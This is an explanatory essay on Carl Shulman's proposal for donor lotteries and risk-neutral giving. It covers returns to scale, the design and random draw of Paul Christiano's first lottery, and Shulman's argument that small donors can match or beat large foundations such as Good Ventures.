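# Carl Shulman on donor lotteries and risk-neutral giving

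## Why a small donor might prefer a small chance of a large donation (2012 to March 2016)

In a donor lottery, several people pay into a common pot, and a random draw picks one of them to decide which charities receive all of it. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to what they paid in. If ten people put in $1,000 each, every one of them has a one in ten chance of directing $10,000. The winner keeps none of the money, and charities as a group receive the same total as they would have without the draw.

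The idea comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about how to do the most good with limited money and time. In the disclosures to *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, a post from the winter of 2016 to 2017, he lists work for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University; consulting for Open Philanthropy, which advises a multibillion-dollar foundation on its grants; and an earlier job at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* (2020) dates his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, to March 2012. He writes there mostly for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out where their efforts will help most.

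His argument uses three terms. A risk-neutral donor ranks options by the expected amount of good done, which is the good in each possible outcome weighted by its probability. She would choose a coin flip between saving twenty-one lives and saving none over saving ten for certain. Returns to scale describe whether the good done per dollar rises, stays constant or falls as a donation grows. A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a charity. The donor takes a tax deduction when she pays in and later advises the charity on where to grant the money. The charity almost always follows this advice, but it doesn't have to.

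### When a donor can ignore risk

People are usually right to be cautious with money they mean to spend on themselves. Their first dollars go on food and rent and their last on things they would hardly miss, so a coin flip between double and nothing is a bad deal. Money for charity is different as long as the donor is small relative to the cause. Shulman argued along these lines in 2012 about whether people who plan to give away their earnings should pursue start-ups despite the risk. Brian Tomasik (2013), who writes on reducing suffering, applied the point to donations. He argued that sparing ten animals is ten times as good as sparing one, whatever the donor feels about it. His example was Vegan Outreach, a leafleting charity with a budget of about $1 million, where he expected a few hundred thousand dollars more to buy roughly proportional results. That estimate seems optimistic for so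 large a sum, since he also grants that the charity reaches the best schools and hires the best staff first, but it is hard to dispute for a gift of $1,000.

*Counterfactual Giving*, a recent paper on the philosopher Patrick Wu's website, illustrates how little most donors add to total giving. Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023. A lawyer on the median salary of $145,760 who gave away all of it would have raised the total by less than a third of a millionth. The paper proposes that people with uncertain incomes give only if they turn out rich. Its main example is an engineer with a 25% chance of earning $200,000 and a 75% chance of earning $100,000. Giving a tenth either way pays for 25 school scholarships on average. Giving about $59,000 after the good outcome and nothing after the bad one pays for 29 on average, and leaves the engineer on average no worse off. This isn't a lottery,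 but the gain arises for the same reason, which is that variance in people's own spending harms them, while variance in one donor's gifts doesn't harm a large scholarship programme.

*Counterfactual Giving* acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether this attitude to risk is reasonable. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of having helped someone has a reason to decline a lottery, and the arithmetic below does not remove that reason.

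Even for a donor who cares only about expected good, whether to be nearly risk-neutral depends on the sums involved. Tomasik recommends risk aversion when giving to small start-up charities with few funders. The project's survival depends on the seed money, later money adds less, and the charity cannot expand quickly even with a windfall of millions. Very large sums also bring diminishing returns. He guesses that $1 billion would be worth at most 300 to 500 times as much to him as $1 million, because he would have to find hundreds of excellent charities or let staff with somewhat different aims choose for him.

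Small donors to a big cause would be wrong to ignore investment risk just because their own donations are small, if they hold the same investments as the other donors. Suppose a billionaire divides $1 billion equally among 1,000 managers, and the best mix for the whole fortune is 60% shares and 40% bonds. A manager would be wrong to put her $1 million entirely into shares on the ground that it is too small to matter, because when her shares fall, the other managers' shares fall too.

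Tomasik, following an argument of Paul Christiano's, gives an example of this. A charity prevents one unit of suffering per dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units per dollar after that. It has $110 million, so an extra dollar prevents 0.9 units. If a crash cuts its income to $90 million, an extra dollar prevents a full unit, but a donor who bet on the stock market then has the least to give. As evidence that donations move with markets, he cites a 28% fall in gifts to Yale in 2008 and 2009, while the market fell 38%. He doubts that the effect is huge, and still thinks altruists should be much closer to risk-neutral than most investors. A donor should worry more about it if her savings are in the same company's stock as those of the cause's main funders.

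Whether a donor wins a random draw is unrelated to the stock market or to how much other people are giving, so her dollars are worth as much to the cause when she wins as when she loses. A small donor can therefore be risk-neutral about a risk that affects only her, provided that the pot is also small relative to the cause's total funding.

### The condition on returns to scale

Risk neutrality only removes an objection to the lottery. A reason to enter has to come from somewhere else. Let V(x) be the good a donor does by directing x dollars. A fair lottery that multiplies her donation by n pays out with probability 1/n, so its expected good is V(nx)/n. She does better by entering when

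V(nx) > n × V(x).

With constant returns the two sides are equal and she has no reason to care either way. With diminishing returns she should simply give the money. Most ways of gambling also lose something to fees or taxes. If that loss, the haircut, is a share h of the expected donation, the winner directs (1 − h)nx and the condition becomes

V((1 − h)nx) > n × V(x).

If each of the winner's dollars does r times as much good as the small donor's would have done, and h is the haircut, entering is worthwhile when r(1 − h) is greater than 1. With a 1% haircut, the winner's dollars must do about 1% more good, but with a 30% haircut they must do about 43% more, which is a lot to expect from scale alone.

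Ben Hoffman's *Claim explainer* (2016) gives two reasons why a larger sum might do more good per dollar. The more modest one is that the donor can expect to spend less time on research. Hoffman, a blogger who put a symbolic $100 into the first lottery, imagines a donor with $5,000 who needs about five hours to choose a charity. The best charity she is likely to find adds a healthy year to someone's life for $250, so her donation buys 20 life-years. Someone she trusts then offers her a 10% chance of $50,000 in exchange for her $5,000. If she wins, she can buy 200 life-years, so the expected total is still 20. But she does the research only if she wins, so her expected research time falls from five hours to half an hour.

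She could also do more research if she wins. If ten hours of research would find a charity 10% more effective, her donation would buy 220 life-years, so entering the lottery gives her an expected 22 life-years for one expected hour of work. In general, if a small donor would spend c hours on research and a winner would spend C hours, a lottery with a 1/n chance of winning saves c − C/n hours in expectation. Here she can double her research from five hours to ten if she wins, and the lottery still saves her four hours in expectation.

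In March 2016, Shulman wrote that nobody can justify spending 1,000 hours researching a $1,000 donation. Publishing the results would let other donors use the research, but some of the work can't be passed on to them. His example was reading enough material from GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to trust its judgment.

A lottery would not save some donors any research. A reader who goes by Aceso Under Glass replied to Hoffman that she was one of them, because she was researching the charity Tostan for her own writing anyway. Her donation also helped persuade readers that she believed what she wrote, and a lottery ticket would do that less well. She added that medium-sized charities will often talk to someone who gives $1,000 to $5,000, so donors may not need to make a large grant to get access to staff. Hoffman agreed that a lottery did not suit her.

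The other gain comes when a grant has a minimum size. Hoffman gives the example of a new programme that can start only with its full initial budget. A pledge drive has failed, and one donor who believes in the programme has a tenth of the money. Her direct gift would achieve nothing, so V(x) is zero and any fair chance at the full amount is better. He compares this with the susu, a savings club whose members pay in every week and take turns receiving the whole pot, so that each can make one large purchase.

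In December 2016, Shulman gave an example of the opposite preference. A charity with a budget of $50,000 may well prefer a certain $10,000 to a 10% chance of $100,000, because the larger sum is twice what it spends in a year and it has no good use for most of that yet. *Counterfactual Giving* gives the example of a library that needs $20,000 for new computers. A donor may sensibly prefer to guarantee the library that sum than to give it an even chance of $50,000, although the expected value of the gamble is $5,000 higher.

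Both kinds of case can arise at the same charity. If the library's supplier sells only in bulk, a donor with $2,000 should want a one in ten chance of $20,000, but a donor who already has $20,000 should not gamble with it. The choice depends on where the donation falls relative to the threshold, not simply on whether the charity is small. For a small cause whose supporters want a lottery but fear a shortfall, Shulman proposed holding the draw among those supporters, so that the money stays in the cause whoever wins.

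Expecting to like the winner's grants if she loses is not a good reason for a donor to enter. Hoffman says a donor who counts those grants as an extra return on her money is double-counting, because if every entrant claimed partial credit for them, the claims would add up to more money than the group has. By his test, she should enter only if she would take the same odds from a casino, or from people who all want to spend the pot on a sports car.

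### Casinos, options and swaps

Shulman had described the basic trade nearly three years earlier, in *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors...*, a post about using casinos or financial markets to turn a small donation into a chance at a large one. *Donor lotteries*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, dates the post to 4 January 2014. Shulman was responding to a blog post by the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. MacAskill liked a project but thought it too lumpy for him, since paying one-fiftieth of the cost of a programme manager would not bring one-fiftieth of her value. Shulman replied that a donor in that position can exchange the gift for a 1/50 chance of making one fifty times as large. If big donors have an advantage, he argued, small donors should stop being defeatist and buy a chance at it.

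The obvious place to buy a small chance of a large sum is a casino. *What are the best standardised repeatable bets*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the house's average share of each stake as 2.7% in European roulette and 1.4% for one of the standard bets in craps. A donor could bet $1,000 on a single roulette number and, if it came up, bet the resulting $36,000 on a group of twelve numbers. She would end up with $108,000 about one time in 114, and her average loss would be a little over 5% of the original $1,000.

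Shulman pointed out in 2016 that tax takes more of the money. A lost stake is not deductible as a charitable gift, so at a 25% tax rate, a donor who could have given $1,000 to charity has only $750 to gamble with. A win counts as income, and American donors could at that time deduct gifts only up to half of their income for the year. Someone with a salary of $50,000 who won $100,000 and gave away all the winnings could deduct only $75,000 that year.

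State lotteries are usually worse, because the operator keeps far more of the ticket money. *The Powerball Lottery Is Now Positive Expected Value for Many Charitable Americans*, a Forum post from a week when the jackpot was worth $929 million as a lump sum, argues that the charitable deduction can make a ticket a good bet for people who would give most of the winnings away. But if Tomasik is right that a billion dollars does at most 500 times the good of a million, each dollar of that jackpot does about half as much good as a dollar in a million-dollar grant. To make up for that, a ticket's expected value in dollars would have to be about twice its price.

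Costs are lowest when donors use investments, according to the abstract of Shulman's 2014 post. Tax is probably the reason, since American investors can set losses against gains and can give away shares that have risen in value without paying tax on the rise. The natural choice is a call option, which pays a large multiple of its price if a share or an index rises far enough above a set level. According to the LessWrong discussion, the gap between buying and selling prices for options on the main American share index is about 10%, which suggests a cost of about 5%, and more for the long shots that a small donor would want. The effort of opening the right account and learning to use it may also defeat the purpose for someone with $1,000 to give. Another drawback, which roulette doesn't share, is that an index option pays when the market booms, and charities are likely to be well funded then.

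Two donors can avoid the house by arranging a swap. In an example that Shulman repeated in March 2016, donor A is about to give $500,000 to a charity that can absorb almost any amount, such as the Against Malaria Foundation. Donor B has $1,000 and thinks her best option needs at least $100,000. B gives her $1,000 to A's charity, and in return A gives $100,000 to B's choice with probability 1/100. A's charity then receives $501,000 with probability 99/100 and $401,000 with probability 1/100, for an average of $500,000. B gets a chance to direct a large donation, and neither donor loses money in expectation. However, B has to find A and trust A to pay. A club of small donors who draw lots for the right to direct their joint giving has similar problems with search and coordination.

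### A ready-made lottery in a donor-advised fund

In March 2016 Shulman concluded that these costs were what kept small donors out. Setting up a lottery takes about as much work for one entrant as for a hundred, so it has economies of scale of its own, and it makes little sense for each donor to arrange one alone. He suggested that some effective altruist looking for a project should build one for everybody, if market research showed demand:

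1. Find an existing nonprofit as a partner or, less attractively, create one.
2. Let people donate easily online, with the money earmarked for the lottery.
3. Collect donations over the year and hold them in a DAF.
4. At the end of the year, use a trusted public source of random numbers to pick a winner, with each donor's chance in proportion to her share of the fund.
5. Invite the winner to recommend a charity for the whole amount, possibly after a long delay for research.

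Using the DAF avoids most of the cost of gambling at a casino. Entrants make a deductible gift whether they win or lose, and the winner has no income to declare because the money never becomes hers. One reader of the post suggested avoiding the overhead by using a cryptocurrency gambling site. Another replied that the winnings would count as the winner's income, and that she could deduct gifts only up to half of it. The drawback of the DAF is that the money can go only to registered charities, which rules out political donations and help to particular individuals.

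A weakness of the plan was that the pot would be whatever came in that year, so an entrant could not know n when she paid. If the fund collected $20,000, her $1,000 would buy a one in twenty chance of a sum too small to pay for a new staff member, and the donors with most reason to enter were those who wanted to fund something on the scale of a new hire. A wealthy donor could solve this by guaranteeing the size of the pot.

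## The first lottery: how it was designed, trusted and drawn (December 2016 to January 2017)

Paul Christiano was the donor who agreed to guarantee the pot. Like Shulman, he advised Open Philanthropy, and he had a donor-advised fund at Vanguard Charitable, an American provider of such accounts. According to a footnote in *Claim explainer*, Shulman came up with the idea and the basic method and asked Christiano to provide the lottery. Christiano then enrolled the entrants and handled the logistics. Shulman announced the lottery on 7 December 2016 in *Donor lotteries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that also answers more than a dozen questions about how a donor lottery should work.

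### The terms, and why they changed

At first, each $1,000 paid into Christiano's DAF bought a 1% chance of directing $99,000 of a $100,000 pot. Christiano would direct the remaining $1,000 to a charity of his choice as payment for his risk. The size of the pot did not depend on how many people entered, because Christiano already had the money in his DAF and held every number that nobody else bought.

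Shulman thought small donors should generally use lotteries to reach between $50,000 and $500,000. Someone who wanted a chance at millions could get to that range first and then look for a much larger donor to bet with. But he warned that a donor that large might overlook good small opportunities and would face diminishing returns. He also didn't want effective altruists to merge all their giving into one pot, because a single mishap or controversy could then affect all of it and the group would lose the local knowledge that separate donors have. For someone with $10 or $100, he suggested starting with an informal draw with a friend.

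By the time entries closed, 18 people had contributed $45,650. Under the original terms, they would have held 45.65% of the numbers. Christiano would have had a 45.65% chance of having $53,350 less to direct and a 54.35% chance of having $45,650 more. On average he would have gained $456.50, or 1% of the entries, for a gamble of about $50,000 either way.

That risk depends on how many numbers are sold. If entrants hold a share p of the numbers, the variance of the provider's result, before the fee, is p(1 − p) × ($100,000)². Per dollar of entries, this is proportional to 1 − p. Christiano therefore estimated that $50,000 of entries would halve his risk per dollar and $100,000 would remove it. When entries seemed likely to total about $50,000, he planned to halve the fee too.

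A few days before the draw, Christiano went further in *Donor lottery details* (2017) and cut the pot to the amount the entrants had put in. One of them was now certain to win and Christiano no longer bore any risk, so he dropped the fee. Organising the lottery had still taken him three or four hours, but he was happy to volunteer the time.

| | First terms | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the winner directs | $99,000 | $45,650 |
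| Chance bought by $1,000 | 1% | 2.19% |
| Fee | 1% | None |
| Chance that some entrant wins | 45.65% | 100% |

Shulman said that the entrants had agreed to the change, and that he wanted a winner so that the organisers could learn from what happened next before anyone tried a larger version. Under the original terms, Christiano would more likely than not have kept control of the money.

The winner could still make a second bet to reach $100,000. At fair odds, that bet would succeed 45.65% of the time. An entrant with $1,000 who planned to make the second bet therefore had a 1% chance (2.19% × 45.65%) of directing $100,000, the same as before but without the fee.

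### Who entered

Contributions ranged from Hoffman's $100 to $5,050 from Timothy Telleen-Lawton, then a member of GiveWell's staff. In GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations for giving season 2016* (2016), he wrote that he had become less sure that following GiveWell's recommendation was his best option. Looking seriously at the alternatives would take a lot of time, but with the lottery he would only need to do it if he won, and he put the chance of that at 5% at the time. His list of things to investigate included animal welfare, political opportunities, small projects and giving the money to someone with better judgment.

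Two of his colleagues gave similar reasons. Helen Toner wanted a chance of giving enough to make a real difference to the organisation that received it. Ajeya Cotra thought a large gift might let a charity start a new sub-programme, and that even a donor who already knew where she would give could gain influence that way. She also wanted to help the lottery start well. Christiano was surprised by how many people took part, but he attributed some of the turnout to novelty. The number of entries was therefore only a rough guide to how many donors would want a lottery every year.

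Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, accepted the argument but leaned towards the view that a donor who knew a suitable person should give the money to that person, which also leaves the research to fewer people. The two methods can be combined, since the recipient can enter a lottery with the money, and a lottery winner can pass the decision to someone else. But unlike a lottery, Karnofsky's method requires a person whose values and judgment the donor trusts.

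### The draw

The organisers needed a random number that none of them could influence, so they used the randomness beacon run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency. Every minute, the beacon published a new string of 512 random bits with a time stamp, a digital signature and a hash of the previous string. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it changes completely if anyone alters the data. Including it makes it hard for even NIST to change an old string without detection. A later NIST reference document also requires a beacon to combine at least two separate random number generators.

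The draw worked as follows:

1. The organisers named a minute in advance: noon Pacific time on 15 January 2017. This date let Americans choose whether to take their tax deduction for 2016 or 2017.
2. They would read the first ten hexadecimal digits of that minute's string as a whole number. Hexadecimal uses sixteen symbols, 0 to 9 and A to F, so ten digits can represent 16¹⁰ numbers, from 0 to 1,099,511,627,775.
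3. Christiano divided this range among the entrants in proportion to their contributions. Each dollar bought about 24 million numbers. He put the boundaries halfway between whole numbers, so that no result could belong to two people.
4. He emailed the terms to the entrants, and nobody objected. He also published a hash of the terms and planned to tweet it. If he had moved a boundary after seeing the result, anyone with a copy of the hash could have shown that the text was different.

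Telleen-Lawton's $5,050 was 11.06% of the pot and gave him the numbers from 0 to about 121.6 billion. Gregory Lewis's $5,000 gave him the next numbers, up to about 242.1 billion.

At noon the first ten digits were 0CF7565C0F. Converting them to a decimal number means multiplying each digit by the power of sixteen for its place and adding the results, with A counting as 10 and F as 15. The total is 55,689,239,567, about 5.06% of the way along the range, so Telleen-Lawton won.

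Telleen-Lawton would probably have lost on the first terms. His $5,050 would have bought 5.05% of the numbers, ending at about 55,525,337,203. If the entrants had been in the same order, the result would have fallen just inside Lewis's range, and Lewis would have directed $99,000. Telleen-Lawton would have needed to put in about $15 more to win. He did not use the second bet to reach $100,000. In his *Donor Lottery Debrief* (2020), he wrote that he had also considered putting the remaining money into a later lottery but decided against it.

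Shulman's announcement contains an error in its example of a 1% chance. It gives the winning range as 0 to 10,995,116,116,278, but that upper limit is ten times the largest possible result, so the holder would always win. The limit should be about 10,995,116,278. Christiano used the correct limit in a side bet with Michael Nielsen. He would owe Nielsen $60,000, to donate as Nielsen pleased, if the beacon's digits on 2 April 2017 fell between the hexadecimal numbers 0000000000 and 028F5C28F5, which is 10,995,116,277 in decimal.

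### What the entrants had to trust

The beacon and the hash protected the draw but did not guarantee payment, and there was no binding contract. Christiano could have broken his word and recommended other charities, and Vanguard Charitable did not have to follow his advice. The entrants relied on his honour and on the damage that publicly breaking a promise would do to his reputation.

Because the DAF could pay only registered charities, Christiano could have misdirected the pot but not kept it. Shulman advised entrants to look for a provider for whom the sum was small, since they would have more to lose in reputation than to gain from cheating. A provider who was giving away $45,650 for the first time would be a worse choice than one who regularly gave much more.

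Shulman also pointed to a precedent, Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation had run since 2002. Two people bet on a future event, and the winner chooses a charity to receive the stakes. The foundation could not legally guarantee that the money would go to that charity either. According to *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), the service is in effect a DAF, with a minimum stake of $200 each, and the charity receives the stakes plus half of the investment income. Losing the other half makes a bet that runs for decades costly. Long Bets shows that people will make conditional donations without a contract, but a foundation that has run a public service for years has more to lose by breaking its word than one individual with a DAF.

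Long Bets also suggested a different way to choose the winner. Two donors could bet on a scientific milestone or an election instead of using a random number. The money would tend to go to the better forecaster, or a donor could bet so that she would have more to donate if a problem she cared about became worse.

Many of the entrants already knew Christiano and one another, but a commenter named Mac did not. Mac thought the lottery was a very good idea but stayed out, because investigating strangers' reputations would take more time than it was worth. This was a problem for a lottery meant to save small donors time. Mac wanted a registered charity to run one every year, suggested GiveWell, and offered to help pay for it. Another reader worried that using an existing charity would bring overheads and legal complications, and suggested character references instead.

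Shulman replied that he hoped an institution would take over. He also noted that six of the 18 entrants worked for GiveWell, which then included Open Philanthropy's staff, while a seventh used to work there and an eighth advised Open Philanthropy. These ties may have reassured a reader who trusted GiveWell, but they also make the lottery's success weak evidence of whether strangers would send money to Christiano. The organisers soon acted on Mac's suggestion, though not with GiveWell. Deere (2017) reported in *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* that Shulman and Christiano had asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to run the next one.

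### Why swaps worked better than paying into the fund

Vanguard Charitable accepted only contributions of $5,000 or more, and 13 of the 18 entrants gave less. At first, the plan was for these smaller donors to pool their money and send it in together, with separate numbers for each person. One commenter with $1,000 asked another with $2,000 to team up. The second, who had already been put in touch with other small donors, invited the first to join them but thought the inconvenience might be discouraging some people from entering.

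By 11 December, Christiano was using donation swaps instead. Suppose he plans to give $100,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An entrant gives the institute $1,000 and tells him, and he then gives $1,000 less. The institute receives the same total, he has $1,000 more for the lottery, and the entrant has made an ordinary online donation, which her employer may match. Rebecca Raible, who had written in the GiveWell post that the lottery was logistically challenging for her that year, joined on 12 December with $2,000.

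Christiano concluded that future lotteries should probably use swaps throughout. But swaps depend on the provider having a suitable gift to reduce. Some donors also still faced tax problems, and one commenter outside the United States wanted to enter but could not arrange a tax deduction in time.

### Paying for other people's charities

Some donors worried more about the other entrants than about the provider. If someone with different values wins, the losers' money goes to charities they might never have chosen.

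Shulman answered with an example in which ten people each put in $10,000. Nine times out of ten, a given entrant loses, and her $10,000 goes to another person's choice. One time in ten, she wins and directs the other nine people's $90,000 as well as her own money. Her average net transfer to the others is

0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $90,000 = 0.

She is not subsidising anyone on average, even if she thinks the other entrants' charities are useless.

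Choosing a lottery full of careful donors doesn't help her either. Suppose two lotteries have each raised $40,000, one from careful donors and the other from careless ones, and she has $10,000 to enter. If she joins the careful donors and loses, they direct her money. But if she wins, she directs their $40,000, when she could have won the careless donors' money instead. Whichever lottery she joins, each group directs $40,000 on average and she directs $10,000.

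Other entrants sometimes felt that a winner should consider the losers' values. A reader of *Claim explainer* showed that this makes no difference if everyone does it equally. Suppose A and B each put in $1, and whoever wins spends a quarter of the $2 on the other's priorities. A gets $1.50 spent on her priorities if she wins and $0.50 if she loses, for an average of $1, the amount she put in. She comes out ahead only if she expects B to be generous while planning to ignore B's wishes herself, and the reader thought effective altruists shouldn't treat one another that way.

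The same objection came up years later in the comments on Kaufman's *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* (2022). Matthew Dahlhausen imagined sharing a lottery with people who wanted to build monuments to Cthulhu, dye cats purple and plant more shrubs in their neighbourhood. Linch, another commenter, replied that a bet with a positive expected value is worth taking whatever the other players want. Dahlhausen agreed that this was true even if the losers' money disappeared into a black hole.

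Shulman allowed one exception. Entering the lottery could make things worse if other entrants would fund something actively harmful and would do more harm per dollar with a larger sum.

An effective altruist later tested the limits of this exception by imagining a lottery with the devil, who keeps his bargains. A donor and the devil each put in $10,000 and toss a coin. If the donor wins, she has $20,000 and, with increasing returns, does more than twice as much good. If she loses, she does no good with the money. The devil has trillions of dollars, so $10,000 more or less makes no difference to how much evil he does. So she should accept the bet.

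To see when this fails, let V(x) be the good she does with x dollars and H(x) the harm the other person does. If each stakes x and the other person has a total budget of D, the bet changes the expected outcome by

[½V(2x) − V(x)] − [½H(D + x) + ½H(D − x) − H(D)].

The first bracket is her gain from scale. The second is the extra harm expected from making the other person's budget uncertain, which is about zero for the devil. One reader gave the example of a terrorist group that has $10,000 and needs $100,000 for an attack. Here the second bracket is large, because the group can do nothing without a lottery, so nobody should give it a one in ten chance of the full amount. Another reader worried about evil that is most efficient on a small scale, but then the second bracket is negative. The bet reduces expected harm because the group loses more capacity for harm when it loses than it gains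 when it wins.

Even the terrorist example depends on who provides the lottery. On Christiano's first terms, anyone could buy a 1% chance for $1,000 whether or not others entered, so a donor who joined gave a harmful entrant no extra help. This changed slightly when he made the pot equal to the entries, because each new entrant then gave everyone else a smaller chance of a larger sum. Toner's $2,500, for example, gave her a 5.5% chance of directing $45,650. Without the last entry, of $5,000, she would have had a 6.2% chance of directing $40,650. Her expected donation was $2,500 either way, but the difference would matter if an entrant was planning something harmful that only the larger sum made possible.

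The arithmetic covers only averages, so it doesn't answer some of the remaining objections. After conceding Linch's point, Dahlhausen said he would still regret seeing a careless winner spend the money. He was also uneasy about long odds. Someone who enters every year for forty years with a 1% chance each time has a 67% chance of never choosing where any of the money goes. He would be more comfortable with a 10% chance, which lowers that figure to about 1.5%.

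Lorenzo Buonanno, who won a later $500,000 lottery and strongly supports the idea, raised a concern about the effect on the community as a whole. If half the entrants care about insects and half about mental health, splitting the money may do more good than giving it all to one cause. A single winner might also fund a risky project that most other donors had rejected as harmful. Both problems grow with the size of the pot relative to the field, so an entrant worried about them has a reason to prefer a smaller lottery.

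## Shulman's case that small donors can match or beat the largest foundations (winter 2016 to 2017)

While Christiano was still taking entries, Shulman published a longer argument, *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*. He argued that a small donor can easily do as much good per dollar as a giga-donor, his word for a donor with billions of dollars and professional research staff, and should plan to do more. He was disagreeing with some effective altruists, who thought that small donors should accept doing less good per dollar than a large foundation because they have less time, skill and money. His main example of a giga-donor was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which had about $10 billion and took advice from Open Philanthropy.

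Shulman had ties to several of the organisations he discussed. Besides consulting for Open Philanthropy, he had advised the EA Giving Group, a donor-advised fund whose grants are among his main evidence. He had also consulted for two of the fund's largest recipients, the Centre for Effective Altruism and its careers service, 80,000 Hours. He disclosed these ties at the top of the post.

### How to match a foundation

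Suppose Good Ventures is about to give a charity $500,000. A small donor gives the charity $1,000 and emails Open Philanthropy, asking it to recommend $1,000 less. The charity still receives $500,000, and Good Ventures has $1,000 more to spend elsewhere. Effective altruists call this funging. It works like the donation swaps in Christiano's lottery, except that the small donor asks for nothing in return.

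Good Ventures would have funded its best opportunities without her, so the extra $1,000 pays for the least valuable thing it expects to fund. Shulman calls this the foundation's last dollar. A donor who expects to choose worse than Open Philanthropy can get the value of that last dollar by sending one email. Warren Buffett did something similar when he pledged more than $30 billion to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own foundation.

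The method depends on the large donor's cooperation. Let L be the good done by the foundation's last dollar and M the good done by an extra dollar at the charity. If the foundation cuts its grant by a share f of her gift, each of her dollars does

f × L + (1 − f) × M.

With full funging, f is 1 and she gets L. If the foundation ignores her email, she gets M, which could be lower than L if the charity already has most of the money it can use. She also needs to pick a grant the foundation would otherwise have made in full, and to share the foundation's aims closely enough to value what it funds later.

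In 2015, Open Philanthropy had tried to avoid funging small donors. Karnofsky explained that if it waited until February to fill the remaining funding gaps at GiveWell's top charities, individuals' gifts would only save Good Ventures money, and they would have a reason to stop giving. Matching their gifts dollar for dollar would let their choices determine how much Good Ventures gave. He preferred splitting, in which Good Ventures paid a fixed share of each charity's funding gap regardless of what others gave. A small donor's dollar was then supposed to add a full dollar to the charity's budget.

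Shulman pointed out in August 2016 that this fails when an unfilled gap carries over to the next year. Suppose the large donor fills half of the remaining gap every year. A small donor's $100 makes the gap $100 smaller, so the large donor gives $50 less the next year, then $25 less, then $12.50 less. After those three years, the charity has only $12.50 more than it would have had without the small donor's gift. In an extreme version, the large donor fills half of a $1 billion gap every day for 31 days and ends up paying for all but 47 cents, so a small donor's gift on the first day makes almost no difference.

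Funging is weaker if some needs disappear before anyone meets them. If a share d of the unmet need disappears each year, $100 prevents 100 × d of that loss in the first year. The effect then shrinks each year by a factor of (1 − d)/2, because only part of the need survives and the large donor fills half of it. The total is

$100 × 2d/(1 + d),

which is about $18 if 10% disappears each year and $67 if half does. A reader added that an early gift to a young charity may help it grow and so increase next year's gap. Shulman agreed, and counted this as part of the rate at which opportunities disappear.

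Whether a donor should mind the hidden funging depends on how she values Good Ventures' last dollar. Shulman thought that dollar had a good chance of doing more good than one spent on the Against Malaria Foundation's bednets, so to him the funging might even be an improvement. But donors who preferred bednets had relied on Open Philanthropy's assurances, and he wanted Open Philanthropy to correct those assurances.

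### Why the last dollar might be beatable

In 2016, Open Philanthropy expected to finish investigating more than $100 million of grants, and it recommended another $50 million for GiveWell's top charities. Together these came to about 1.5% of Good Ventures' money. Good Ventures was saving the rest and paying for research that should improve its later choices. A small donor who gives to a charity today is therefore betting that the gift will do more good than money that experts will spend years later, when they know more.

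Shulman thought this was a hard standard to beat. He expected Good Ventures to find better uses for its last dollar than GiveWell's top charities. He had in mind a mix of policy work, animal welfare, reducing global catastrophic risks, and science such as gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population and might eradicate diseases carried by insects. Even so, he had been recommending other donations for years.

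His reason was diminishing returns. He used logarithmic returns as an illustration, meaning that doubling a field's funding always does the same amount of good. If the good done is k × ln(F), where F is the field's funding, an extra dollar adds k/F. An extra dollar therefore does 90% less good when a field has grown from $5 million to $50 million, and 99% less when it has reached $500 million.

This gives a rough test for giving early. Suppose that by the time the foundation spends its money, research has made each dollar m times as effective, investment has turned each dollar into i dollars, and the field has grown g times. The early dollar does more good if

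g > m × i.

A donor who gives before the field grows tenfold does more good than one who waits, even if research triples the value of each of the later donor's dollars and investment doubles their number.

However, the foundation doesn't have to spend its last dollar in the field that has grown. Open Philanthropy was large compared with other funders of work on factory farming or AI risk, but in global health it was small next to the Gates Foundation, and its money would barely change the value of an additional dollar there. Suppose the first dollars in a neglected field do five times as much good as a dollar in global health. Under logarithmic returns, the foundation should stop expanding the neglected field once its funding has grown fivefold, and put the rest into global health. An early donor's dollar then does at most five times as much good as the foundation's last dollar, however much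 money the foundation has.

She also has to explain why the foundation has left such a good opportunity for her. Shulman accepted this, and most of the post is about possible explanations.

### The advantages of a middle-sized donor

One explanation is that a grant can put the donor's whole organisation at risk. Suppose a $100,000 grant would do as much good as $300,000 of the donor's usual giving, but has a 0.1% chance of causing a scandal that destroys a tenth of the value of everything else the donor will do. For a donor with $10 billion, the expected cost is $1 million, which exceeds the $300,000 benefit, so it should refuse. For a donor with $1 million, the expected cost is only $100. Karnofsky had written that each grant reflects to some degree on all of Open Philanthropy's staff, who then numbered more than 20. Controversial grants can also take up managers' time and hurt morale. Shulman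 warned that small donors should still worry about damage to the wider movement or cause, since a donor's small size does not reduce that damage.

Depending on one funder can also be bad for a charity. Its researchers may avoid conclusions the funder would dislike, and outsiders may dismiss its advocacy as speaking for the funder. If the charity comes to rely on the money, the funder can't stop giving without risking the charity's collapse. GiveWell limited the share of its operating budget that came from Good Ventures for such reasons. American tax law adds another problem. Many charities must show that a third of their support comes from the public, and one donor's gifts count towards this only up to 2% of total support. Shulman doubted that the tax rule often mattered, and suggested that a large donor could offer to match smaller gifts where it did.

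Middle-sized donors may also have more time for each dollar. Shulman estimated that Open Philanthropy was allocating well over $1,000 per hour of total staff time. A lottery winner who spent 200 hours on a $100,000 grant would allocate $500 an hour. He considered the objection that if more research is worth paying for, Open Philanthropy could hire the researchers itself, or the winner could publish her findings and let Open Philanthropy act on them. He answered that hiring takes managers' time and creates risks for the organisation, and that a new donor can avoid both. A winner can also be more confident that the research serves her own aims.

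Differences in values probably mattered most, and Shulman thought they explained much of the success he had seen among small donors. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages on egg farms spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen has two years that are 25% better, the equivalent of one hen-year costs a cent. A donor who values a human year 100 times as much as a hen's year would still find the campaigns 100 times as cost-effective as the malaria charity, but they would be worthless to a donor who thinks hens don't matter.

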